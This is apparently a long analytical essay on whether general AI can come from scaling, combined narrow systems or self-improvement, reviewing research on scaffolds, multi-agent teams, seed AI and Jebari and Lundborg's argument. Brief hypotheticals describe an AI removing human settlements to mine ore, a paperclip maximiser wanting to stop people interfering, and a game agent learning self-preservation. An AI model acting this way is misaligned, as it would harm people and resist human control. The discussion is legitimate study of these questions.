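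The rest of the objection concerns lasting learning. A model can keep notes and read them later, but five years of practice at a firm also change what an accountant notices. Developers can continue training a model on its experience at a particular firm, but this often damages abilities it already had. They can also release a new version every few months, which incorporates general lessons but hardly any of what happened at one firm. Patel, who took the data problem most seriously in 2023, wrote in 2025 that models' inability to learn on the job had become his main reason for expecting slower progress. Larger models make better use of their notes, so scaling may greatly reduce the problem, but no experiment so far shows that scaling will eliminate it.

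Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, makes a more demanding version of the argument. Kriuk accepts that scaling has been very successful at covering a wide range of tasks, but argues that it won't produce a general system, which must also adapt to new tasks without people redesigning it and be able to change its own structure. People still choose the prompts, the training data and dozens of settings, and scaling has contributed almost nothing to systems' ability to change their own structure. For example, a language model given a problem that suits a decision tree, which is a simple sequence of yes-or-no tests, doesn't turn into a decision tree.

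A human brain doesn't turn into a decision tree either. A doctor who needs one writes it down, and a language model can write one as a program and run it. The structural change Kriuk wants might make a machine more efficient, but if people are general without it, general AI doesn't require it. Kriuk's other requirement is more reasonable, since a system that needs a team of engineers for every new job is not doing the job by itself. But language models can increasingly choose prompts and settings, so this obstacle is weaker than it was.

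### What informed people expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main professional society for AI researchers, published a survey with 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. This is the best evidence that scepticism about scaling was common among researchers. However, the question was ambiguous, because someone who expected larger models and steadily improving algorithms to produce general AI together could have answered either way.

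A month later, Google DeepMind published its plan for making general AI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental obstacle that would limit systems built under the current paradigm to human-level ability, and they think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They interpret "the current paradigm" broadly, so they need not disagree with many of the 76%. They also state these views as assumptions for planning, since a safety team has to prepare for the paradigm to succeed even if that is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues, who also mostly work at Google DeepMind, are more cautious. They think effective compute could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade without major obstacles, but that the current paradigm could equally well reach its natural limits by then.

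Survey estimates of when general AI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and revised by people, reviews a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. The median date for machines that could do every job was 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, since a job consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues note that even small changes in wording can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. They also found that people in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

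A record of past forecasts is more useful than another survey. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most but also underestimated progress. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

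Eighteen months of underestimates are a serious problem for anyone who argued that returns were about to collapse. But FrontierMath problems have checkable answers, and reinforcement learning works best on problems of that kind. A similar check in 1985 would have shown that Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast overestimated progress. The recent underestimates are evidence about the near future, but weaker evidence about abilities that have improved slowly throughout.

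Patel changed his mind. In 2023 he gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to general AI by 2040, and a 30% chance that language models and anything like them would fail. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

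Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil is one of the researchers who corrected the constants in the scaling law, so he probably hasn't overlooked the trends. He and Patel may differ partly because they were forecasting different things, since automating all work takes more than matching experts. The rest of their disagreement is largely about whether success in mathematics will spread to work where nobody can check the answer.

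## Whether narrow systems can be combined into a general one

The second route in step 6 of the argument is to combine narrow systems until they cover what no single one can do. People use "combining" for three designs. In the first, designers build modules to fit together into a single mind. In the second, many separate services exchange results, much as firms trade with each other. The third, and the most familiar in 2026, is a general model inside a scaffold, or harness, which gives the model tools, memory and instructions and may run several copies of it together.

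Combining narrow systems can greatly increase the number of jobs they can do. A company with 500 programs can connect them into 125 million different chains of three. If only one chain in a thousand does something useful, the company can do 125,000 jobs. But something has to pick the right chain for each new job, and that requires understanding the job. Whether narrow systems have produced a general one therefore depends on which part handles tasks that nobody foresaw.

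### Minds built from modules

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, described a mind made of simple processes called agents, none of which is intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder activates Add, which activates Find, Get and Put. Minsky thought agents were too different to interpret each other's messages, so in his theory they communicate mainly by switching one another on and off. To do something new, the mind keeps its existing agents and adds new ones that manage them differently. Minsky gave no reliable procedure for producing the right managers, and nobody has built a general system from his theory.

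Goertzel's OpenCog, an open-source project that began in 2008, was much closer to an engineering plan. Each module specialised in one kind of thinking, such as drawing uncertain inferences, evolving small programs, or deciding which information to prioritise. The modules communicated through a shared network of concepts and relations called the Atomspace. If the inference module had too many possible next steps, it could use another module to find which steps had worked in similar cases. Goertzel called this "cognitive synergy", and he expected modules to help each other solve problems that none could solve alone.

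OpenCog's developers used it to control animated dogs that learned tricks, but it never approached human-level ability across many tasks. This is only weak evidence against the design, because the project had a tiny fraction of the money and compute that companies later spent on language models. OpenCog's design allowed for unforeseen tasks only because some of its modules could learn. If a chess program, a route planner and a spam filter shared an Atomspace, each could use very little of what the others stored there.

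### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument the two began on a shared blog in 2008. They mainly disagreed about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but their answers depended on what they thought intelligence was made of.

Hanson thought intelligence was mostly content, by which he meant facts and anything else in a system that helps it pay attention to the right things. He wrote that "AI just won't happen without a whole lot of content" and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. He cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team had working versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing by 1968. Engelbart planned to use each tool to build better ones, but the team did not become radically more productive and lost most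 of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

His essay *Irreducible Detail* applies this to the brain. He thinks the brain is smart mainly because it contains many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and uses many of them for each task. On this view, having more and better modules matters much more than the architecture that organises them. He compares intelligence to codebreaking, which has no method that works on every code and requires knowing many specific things about codes.

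Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was mainly the ability to learn, and that this ability came from a good architecture. He expected that finding this architecture would take only a few deep insights, perhaps ten. His best evidence was chimpanzees. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he said that they know more than people about getting ants out of an anthill with a branch, but that there is no field of science in which they do better because they have more relevant content. Hanson replied, much as Ngo did later, that people surpassed chimpanzees through culture. Since humans have both a different brain and a richer culture, the example can't show which was responsible.

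*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, gives Hanson a slightly better record overall, but Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Cyc now has about 25 million of these facts. Hanson admired it and expected programs that could use Cyc to arrive well before programs that could read ordinary writing. Yudkowsky thought that replacing the English names in Cyc with random symbols would make it obvious that the program contained almost no knowledge of the world. Language models learned from ordinary writing, without Cyc.

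Hanson's views on computation proved more accurate than Yudkowsky's. He credited most successes in AI to cheaper hardware, which let researchers apply old methods with more computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, and nobody has come close to achieving this. Hanson also expected designs to converge on a standard, as they have in most technologies. Nearly all leading language models now use versions of one architecture, the transformer, so an improvement to one can usually help the others.

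It is less clear how well systems can share what they have learned. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs that had each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect think in different languages. The review disagrees, because developers can attach a network trained on images to a language model, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their parameters. Commenters on the review objected that averaging works only if the networks started from the same partly trained model, and that developers usually train new models without reusing old ones.

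Both men were partly right on the central point. Language models needed a vast amount of human content, as Hanson expected, but they learned it all through a single method, and nobody had to divide it into modules and connect them. Hanson could reply that training creates modules inside the network, and many recent models do have a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. However, when Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues examined such a model in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), they found no obvious division of the experts by topic. Such models may divide the work in some other way, but they don't look like collections of narrow systems for biology, law and chess.

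### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed the second design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Its parts are services, AI systems that each do a bounded job with limited time and resources, such as translating a document or testing a circuit. They communicate like customers and suppliers. One requests a result in an agreed form and another delivers it, and neither needs to know much about the whole. When a new task comes up, other services develop a service for it. The argument that this would be enough has four steps:

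1. Developing an AI system consists of tasks such as collecting data, choosing a design, training and testing.
2. People can build a service for each of these tasks.
3. Together, these services can develop a service for any task that a general agent could learn.
4. Services can therefore cover everything a general agent could do, even if no general agent exists.

The argument for step 3 is that even a general agent has to learn skills it doesn't start with, and a group of services could carry out the same learning process. Suppose a vet wants a program that detects lameness in horses from video. One service could gather the videos, another could label them, and others could train and test the program.

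But someone would also have to notice that all the videos showed racehorses, or realise that the vet wanted an early warning rather than a diagnosis. Every project raises different problems of this kind. A service that could handle them for any client in any field would be about as general as a human engineer, and without such a service, people would have to handle them. Drexler's argument gives a good reason to think that general ability doesn't require a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals. That was his main concern, because he was writing about safety, but the argument doesn't show that all the parts can be narrow.

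In a 2019 commentary, Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Ngo's argument about jobs with little data also counts against step 3. A service that develops other services has no more chief executives' careers to learn from than a human developer does, so it would need to generalise from other tasks. Dividing the job among smaller services may not help, because a chief executive's decisions about strategy and hiring have to fit together.

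Companies do sell AI as a service in 2026, but the same general model often translates a contract, summarises it and writes the program that files it. One broad model has proved more convenient than a separate one for each job. The economic pressure to keep services separate has been weaker than Drexler's account suggests, though he did not claim that general models were impossible.

### An attempted proof that specialists are better

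Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, tried to prove that a system of specialised agents learns far more efficiently than one large model. In the simplest version, a router sends each input to one of K specialists. If N is the number of training examples, the errors are roughly

$$\text{single model: } N^{-1/D} \qquad \text{specialists: } K \cdot N^{-1/d}$$

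Here D is the number of features the single model has to consider together, and d is the largest number any specialist has to consider. The errors differ because examples become sparser as the number of features grows. A grid with ten points along each feature has 1,000 points for three features and a trillion for twelve. With a trillion examples, ten specialists, D = 12 and d = 3, the single model's error is 0.1 and the specialists' error is 10 × 0.0001, or 0.001.

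This result depends on an unequal comparison. The specialists are given a perfect division of the world into simple tasks, while the single model has to learn without using any of that structure. Real networks do find structure in their data, which is why they can recognise photographs with millions of pixels. Liao and colleagues also assume that different tasks need almost entirely separate information, which excludes transfer, the main advantage a single model is supposed to have.

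Liao and colleagues call their second argument the Average Trap. If one task works best with a parameter set to 0 and another works best with it set to 10, a shared value of 5 suits neither. But a large model has many parameters and can use different ones for different inputs. A mixture of experts does this inside one model, and Liao and colleagues accept that it relies on the same principle as their router.

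They then add a penalty for sending inputs to the wrong specialist and conclude that an intermediate number of agents is best, but their formula doesn't support this. Its first term, the specialists' error, is proportional to K, so it rises as K grows, although they describe it as falling. The routing penalty rises too, so the total in the formula as printed is lowest with a single agent. They could repair the formula by making d fall as the specialists become narrower, which is plausible, but they would then have to show how quickly it falls.

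The router also has nowhere to send a task that none of the K specialists covers. This is the old objection that designers can't list every task in advance. A more flexible system could split the new task into familiar parts, but the component that split it would have to understand something no specialist had been trained on. So the proof shows at best that specialists can do a known set of tasks efficiently, which falls well short of general AI.

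### A shared language for the parts

Narrow systems also have trouble using one another's results. A chess engine produces moves and a program that predicts protein shapes produces coordinates, so neither can use the other's output. Engineers can write a converter for each useful pair, but 500 programs form almost 125,000 pairs.

In the third design, language models largely solve this problem. A model can read a request in English, write the input that a specialised program needs, and explain the output to another model. Parts made by different companies can work together without sharing any parameters, which Yudkowsky's example of the apple did not anticipate. However, a model reading the text gets only what the writer included. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes, which suggests how much can get lost. The common language also comes from the general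 model, so this design is a poor example of narrow systems becoming general by themselves.

The third design handles unforeseen tasks in the same way. It consists of a general model, copies of that model, and tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a Python interpreter. The model reads the new task, decides which tools might help and writes instructions for the copies. If the search engine breaks, the system becomes worse at finding facts, but without the model it can't start the task.

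### Errors that compound

Even if each part can use the others' output, a long chain of parts may be unreliable. If a job needs all n steps to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step job succeeds about 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each is 99.5% reliable. A fairly small improvement in the parts can therefore make an unreliable system useful.

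Checking can have the same effect. Suppose that a check catches a failed step with probability c, never rejects a good step, and allows one retry, which succeeds with probability r. The reliability of each step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,r$$

| Each step | 20 steps | 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% reliable, no checking | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% reliable, no checking | 90% | 37% |
| 95% reliable, check catches every error, retry 95% reliable | 95% | 61% |
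| 95% reliable, check catches 80% of errors, retry 95% reliable | 79% | 9% |
| 95% reliable, check catches every error, retry 50% reliable | 60% | 0.6% |

The fourth row shows why a good check matters. Unlimited retries would raise its result for 20 steps only from 79% to 81%, because retrying can't fix an error that the check has missed. The last row represents a system that tends to repeat its mistakes, as copies of the same model may well do. Asking a second copy to try again helps much less if it misunderstands the problem in the same way.

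Checking only the finished result works for short jobs. With ten independent attempts at the unchecked 20-step chain, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. A 200-step chain at 95% reliability per step needs about 28,500 attempts on average. Long jobs therefore need checks along the way. Liao and colleagues similarly recommend placing a critic after a long chain to filter out accumulated errors, and a vote or verification before any critical decision.

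LeCun made a version of this objection against language models in 2023. He argued that if each token has some chance of taking the answer off course, long answers should almost always go wrong. His formula treats every mistake as final. But reasoning models have become more accurate by reasoning at greater length, because they can go back and correct mistakes. The objection is still strong for actions that can't be undone, such as sending money to the wrong supplier, and for work in which nobody can tell whether a step was good.

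### How much a scaffold adds

Tests can measure how much a scaffold contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real problems from software projects under different conditions.

| What GPT-4 Turbo could use | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Relevant files, with one chance to write a solution | 2.7% |
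| An ordinary command line | 11.0% |
| Commands designed for language models | 18.0% |

The model's parameters stayed the same, so the scaffold made it almost seven times as successful. Some of the gain came from letting the model run programs and see the results, and some from simpler commands for searching and editing files. The scaffold did not contain solutions to the problems, but its designers knew that the work would be programming, and a scaffold made for software repair wouldn't necessarily help with tax returns.

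Extra copies of a model can also help. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a team of Claude Opus 4 leading copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on its internal test of research tasks. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which is easy to divide among assistants. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a related test of finding facts that are hard to find online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from doing more work, which a single agent could also do given enough time and room for its notes.

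In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, keeping the tools and token budgets the same. On financial analysis, where agents can investigate different questions at once, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that worked without checking one another multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator.

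These results make it hard to defend any general rule that more agents are better. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that teams of agents often fail, but attribute this to badly designed connections between the agents. They describe most current systems as fixed pipelines that only look like real teams of agents. Bad design could reasonably explain many failures, but if every failure counts as bad design, no experiment could count against their theory. They therefore need a way to identify good designs before seeing the results.

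### Networks of agents and the Navier–Stokes proof

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take seriously the idea that general ability could first appear in a network. They describe a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that together have general ability although none has it alone. In their example, a coordinating agent produces a financial report by having one agent find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them with a program, and then writing up the results. Nobody would need to plan such a network as a whole, because agents from different companies could find and hire each other.

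The patchwork hypothesis is more plausible than the same claim about chess programs and spam filters, because its agents are already broad. Each can read instructions and explain its results, and one that programs poorly can delegate to one that programs well. A group can therefore make up for abilities that some of its members lack, but not for one that they all lack. If no agent can learn from months of experience at a firm, exchanging messages will not by itself give the group that ability. Someone would have to add a memory system, and the evidence for the hypothesis would then depend on how well that system worked. Tomašev and colleagues present the hypothesis as a reason to prepare safeguards, and don't claim that any existing network has reached general intelligence.

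OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is a large-scale example of agents working together. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find it, equivalent to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the idea, but the agents still had to turn it into a complete proof.

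The 10,000 agents ran on a language model that could already read, write programs and reason about mathematics, so this is not a case of narrow systems adding up to a general one. A single agent could attempt a question about tax law, whereas Minsky's Find or Put could do nothing useful alone. Working as a team multiplied an ability that each agent already had to some degree. It let them explore many approaches at once and finish in days, but it did not widen the range of tasks the model could handle.

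Mathematics also suits such a team unusually well. Many agents can attempt different lemmas, the smaller results that a proof relies on, and a computer can reject a false step before others build on it. This is close to the third row of the table on errors, where checks catch everything and retries usually succeed. Ten thousand agents running a company could not check a strategy this way, and they would often have to wait for customers and rivals to react before continuing.

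Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which are scaling, new paradigms, recursive improvement and large collectives of agents. The agents in these collectives are already general, and working together makes them more powerful. The patchwork hypothesis requires something harder, that a collective can be general when its members are not. The Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence that a collective can make general agents more powerful, at least in mathematics, but very weak evidence that it can produce generality its members lack.

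## Whether a narrow system can become general by itself

If people could build a limited system that was good at improving itself, they might not need to scale or combine systems. They would only have to start it, and it would improve itself until it reached general intelligence.

Good's self-improving machine is the best-known precursor of the idea that a narrow system could become general by itself, but it already surpasses every person before it designs a better machine. Good also discussed machines of ordinary human intelligence, in response to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building one was pointless when people could make human brains by having children. Good replied that a machine costing twice as much as one of ordinary intelligence would probably be ultraintelligent.

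### Seed AI

In an early mailing-list post, Yudkowsky defined "seed AI" as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it, including its basic design. It makes itself more intelligent, uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until its hardware stops it or it can develop nanotechnology. LessWrong's *Seed AI* adds that the program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach human level or beyond after many rounds of self-improvement, so in this version a limited system does become general by itself.

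In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed the claim that self-modifying systems without general intelligence can start an open-ended build-up of complexity as an assumption safety engineers should make, whether or not it was likely. He explained that someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer should assume ten times as much. Elsewhere he warned that seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, because self-improvement achieves little until a system has some intelligence.

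An optimising compiler, which rewrites other programs so that they run faster, illustrates the difficulty. Programmers can run it on its own code. The new compiler works faster but applies the same optimisations, so running it on itself again soon achieves nothing. To keep improving, it would have to invent new optimisations, and for that it would need to understand what programs are for.

Chalmers noted that self-improvement could in principle start far below human level, as long as each version could produce a significantly better one. He wasn't sure that a system starting that low was possible, since the clearest case of a system able to amplify intelligence is a human being. He mentioned two other candidates. One is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody had built one, and Chalmers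 saw large practical obstacles. The other is evolution, in which animals produce more intelligent descendants without designing them.

A lot depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose a system starts at 1% of human level on some scale, and every version is 10% better than the one before. It will pass human level after 49 rounds. Chalmers also considered a case where a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the system never gets more than about 21% better than it started, which leaves it at about 1.2% of human level however many rounds it goes through.

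In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) gives reasons to expect diminishing returns. Researchers usually find the easiest ideas first. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Bottlenecks also limit improvement. If engineers can eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but can't reduce the rest, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster.

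Thorstad argued against growth far beyond human level, and was willing to grant that machines might approach human level. But a weak seed AI faces an extra difficulty because its programmers are better at programming than it is and have already found the easy improvements. Its main advantages are speed and patience. Even reaching human level might not be enough for unlimited growth. The AI researcher J. S. Hall pointed out that a machine might be able to build its equal without being able to improve itself forever.

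The idea of seed AI also assumed that a system's intelligence is in its source code. The code that trains a language model can be fairly short, and most of what the model can do depends on billions of parameters set during training. There is no known way for a person or the model itself to make the model generally more intelligent by reading and editing those parameters. A language model can help write the code that trains its successor, but the successor still has to learn its abilities from data.

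### Search that produces an agent

Bostrom described a route that doesn't require a system to rewrite itself. In *Superintelligence* he warned that even in "tool AI", software not designed to pursue goals, agent-like behaviour might "emerge spontaneously and haphazardly" from a powerful search. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that seemed indispensable. The search found a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The example illustrates how little designers may know about what a search will find, but it isn't evidence that a search can produce general intelligence, because the search solved only a narrow problem.

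In *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a reading group's discussion of this passage, one participant objected that they could pause an ordinary constraint solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions) and predict its next steps, so they were confident that no agent would appear inside it. They were less sure about opaque searches, such as those using neural networks. Another participant added that a search might find an agent whose goals differ from the goal of the search.

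The important difference between route planning and training a neural network is what each searches through. A route planner searches through routes, and no route is an agent, so it can't find one however long it runs. Training searches through possible settings of the network's parameters, and some settings of a large enough network might make it plan and pursue goals. Whether training finds those settings depends on whether they help with the training task.

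### The argument that AlphaZero cannot become a general agent

Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that no specialised agent can become general through self-improvement, and use AlphaZero as their main example. By a general agent they mean one that can act in a diverse set of situations. This is a matter of degree and has little to do with skill. A cat is a very general agent though not a brilliant one, while AlphaZero beats every human at chess and can do almost nothing else. Their argument has five steps:

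1. To act, an agent needs beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be.
2. An agent can act in many different situations only if it has desires that apply to them.
3. An agent can get new beliefs by learning from the world, but it can get new desires only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
4. A desire confined to one domain can't produce a desire that reaches beyond it.
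5. A specialised agent therefore can't become a general one by itself.

The first step is a standard philosophical theory of action, often explained by comparing beliefs to a map and desires to a destination. A better map helps travellers reach their destination but doesn't give them one. Jebari and Lundborg attribute a desire to anything whose behaviour becomes easier to predict as a result, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness.

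They support the third step by comparing how the world affects beliefs and desires. People who believe it is raining can check by looking out of the window. Nothing they see there can confirm or refute a wish for rain, so that wish has to come from something else they want, such as a good harvest.

The fourth step introduces the idea of a productive desire, which can direct behaviour in many kinds of situations, usually by combining with beliefs to produce more specific desires.

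| System | Its desire | What the desire can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Switch on the air conditioning at a set reading | Nothing further |
| AlphaZero | Reach a winning position on its board | Wanting to make a particular move |
| Rabbit | Satisfy its hunger | Wanting to eat some salad it has noticed |
| Paperclip maximiser | Make as many paperclips as possible | Wanting to win at chess, or to stop people interfering, if that would mean more paperclips |

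People easily overestimate how much a machine wants. A thermostat doesn't want the room to be comfortable. If it did, it would have reason to close the blinds on a hot day. It will also cool a room that is already cold if the sun shines on its thermometer. Similarly, AlphaZero doesn't want to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

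Jebari and Lundborg consider the objection that a machine might seem narrow only because it is ignorant. They imagine Iron Ore AI, which has the desire to turn iron ore into pig iron but knows very little. Its makers think it is a specialised tool. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns that there is a lot of ore under human settlements, that removing the settlements is the best way to reach it, and that the residents would object. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the machine was a general agent from the start, limited only by its low intelligence, as a dog is. They call this accidental emergence, to distinguish it from the spontaneous emergence they consider impossible. They think accidental emergence is unlikely because someone would probably build such a machine only on purpose, but they don't defend this at length.

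This reply shows that step 4 rules out little, because it is close to true by definition. A desire counts as productive if it can lead to behaviour in many situations, so any desire that did lead to such behaviour must already have been productive. The difficult part is identifying which real systems have confined desires, preferably before they do anything alarming.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a computer game in which a character has to save sheep from a wolf. He suggests that the program learns to preserve itself, since a dead character saves no sheep. Jebari and Lundborg answer that it has only learned a sequence of key presses and wouldn't avoid a different predator. That is probably right for a program trained in a single maze, but one trained in thousands of mazes with hundreds of predators might well avoid a new one. Whether a program learns to avoid new predators therefore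 depends more on its training than on its goal.

### Ngo's reply

Ngo replied soon after Jebari and Lundborg's paper appeared in a journal in October 2020. He first objected that the published version misquotes Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve "its goals" in a wide range of environments, when they wrote only "goals". With the extra word, an agent with only one goal can count as superintelligent by achieving it in every environment. Ngo pointed out that a rock would qualify if its goal were to behave like a rock. Jebari and Lundborg also require a superintelligent agent to outperform people, but a rock would meet that requirement too, because people are worse at doing nothing and eventually have to eat.

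Ngo is right about the definition, and AlphaZero isn't highly intelligent under the original wording. But the five steps of Jebari and Lundborg's argument don't use the word "intelligent", so the argument would be just as strong if they described AlphaZero as better than any human at chess instead.

Ngo's next, stronger objection is that if desires come only from earlier desires, no agent could have acquired its first one. Jebari and Lundborg can answer this because they allow for outside influences, though they sometimes leave these out when they state the premise. Ngo argues that the problem arises because they conflate two ways of acquiring a desire. An agent can work out that something new would help it get what it already wants, or something can change the agent itself. For example, a network that learns StarCraft begins with random parameters and no desires. After enough training, it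 acts as if it wants to win, without having reasoned from an earlier desire.

Ngo distinguishes the policy, the trained part that chooses actions, from the optimiser, the procedure that changes the policy during training. If the agent is only the policy, the optimiser is an outside influence, and a general policy that comes out of training hasn't become general by itself. If the agent includes both, the same training is an internal process, and a non-general agent has become general by itself. The computer and its output are the same under both descriptions. Ngo concludes that the line between spontaneous and accidental emergence depends on an arbitrary choice about what to call the agent.

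Jebari and Lundborg could respond that a policy and an optimiser together are general from the start, since the optimiser can produce many kinds of policy. Ngo thought this stretched the meaning of "general" too far, because an optimiser is a simple and blind procedure. The response would also undermine their case against Bostrom. His example was an evolutionary search, which is an optimiser and so would already count as general, which means he never claimed that a non-general agent would become general.

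Part of the original argument still holds. Getting better at chess or running on a faster computer won't give a finished chess policy an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips. Anyone who predicts that a narrow system will become general has to identify what would cause the change. Ngo replies that training can cause it, if the tasks are varied and complex enough. Neither the policy nor its developers need to aim for general agency.

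### From AlphaGo Zero to MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs are a good test, because they improved by themselves in a fairly strong sense. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A search uses these outputs to explore several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The optimiser then adjusts the network so that its outputs more closely match the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, within hours.

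Over about two years, DeepMind's researchers made the method behind this much more general.

| Program | What the developers built in | What the method learned | What one trained network could play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules of Go, and the fact that a position can be turned or mirrored | Go | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules of each game | Go, chess and shogi | One of the three |
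| MuZero (2019) | No rules for looking ahead; it learned to predict what mattered for its choices | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games | One of the sixty |

The third column grows from one game to sixty, while the last column stays at one. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and a MuZero network that had mastered chess was no better at Pac-Man than one with random parameters. So a general method can produce narrow agents, each able to play only one game.

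This supports Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion about AlphaZero. It did improve itself, and very quickly, but only at board games, because only winning affected the training. The method became more general because people redesigned it. But the method did not require the policies to stay narrow. DeepMind (2021) attributed much of the narrowness of earlier agents to a shortage of training tasks, and its XLand agents, which trained on a huge variety of tasks, could play games they had never encountered.

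*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay that describes itself as highly speculative, explains the effect of variety much as Ngo did. Rules of thumb can be enough in a small world, but training in a vast one favours a network that can represent an unfamiliar situation and work out what to do. If that is right, training on chess did not move AlphaZero towards general agency because the world of chess is too small.

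### How text predictors became agents

Language models are a harder case for Jebari and Lundborg. Predicting the next piece of a text looks like a confined goal, like winning at chess, and training for it never requires a model to act on anything outside the text. Yet language models now run programs, search the web and work through long tasks.

Some of this came from predicting text alone. In 2022 researchers at Princeton and Google tested PaLM, a Google model trained only to predict text, in a text-based simulation of a household. To examine a sheet of paper under a lamp, for example, PaLM had to write one command at a time and read the result before choosing the next. With a couple of worked examples in its prompt, it completed 71% of the tasks in its best run, compared with 37% for a system trained on many thousands of demonstrations.

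PaLM's knowledge of houses and much of its planning came from predicting text, and nobody had changed its parameters to make it an agent. But it could act only because people had chosen the tasks that gave it a goal, written the examples, and connected it to the simulation with a program that passed on its commands.

Further training then made models much easier to direct. GPT-3 often responded to an instruction by continuing it, as if it were the start of a web page. For InstructGPT, released in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 people to write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts, then used these to train it further. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Because this addition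 was so small, it probably made the model use abilities it already had in the way people wanted, rather than creating most of its abilities.

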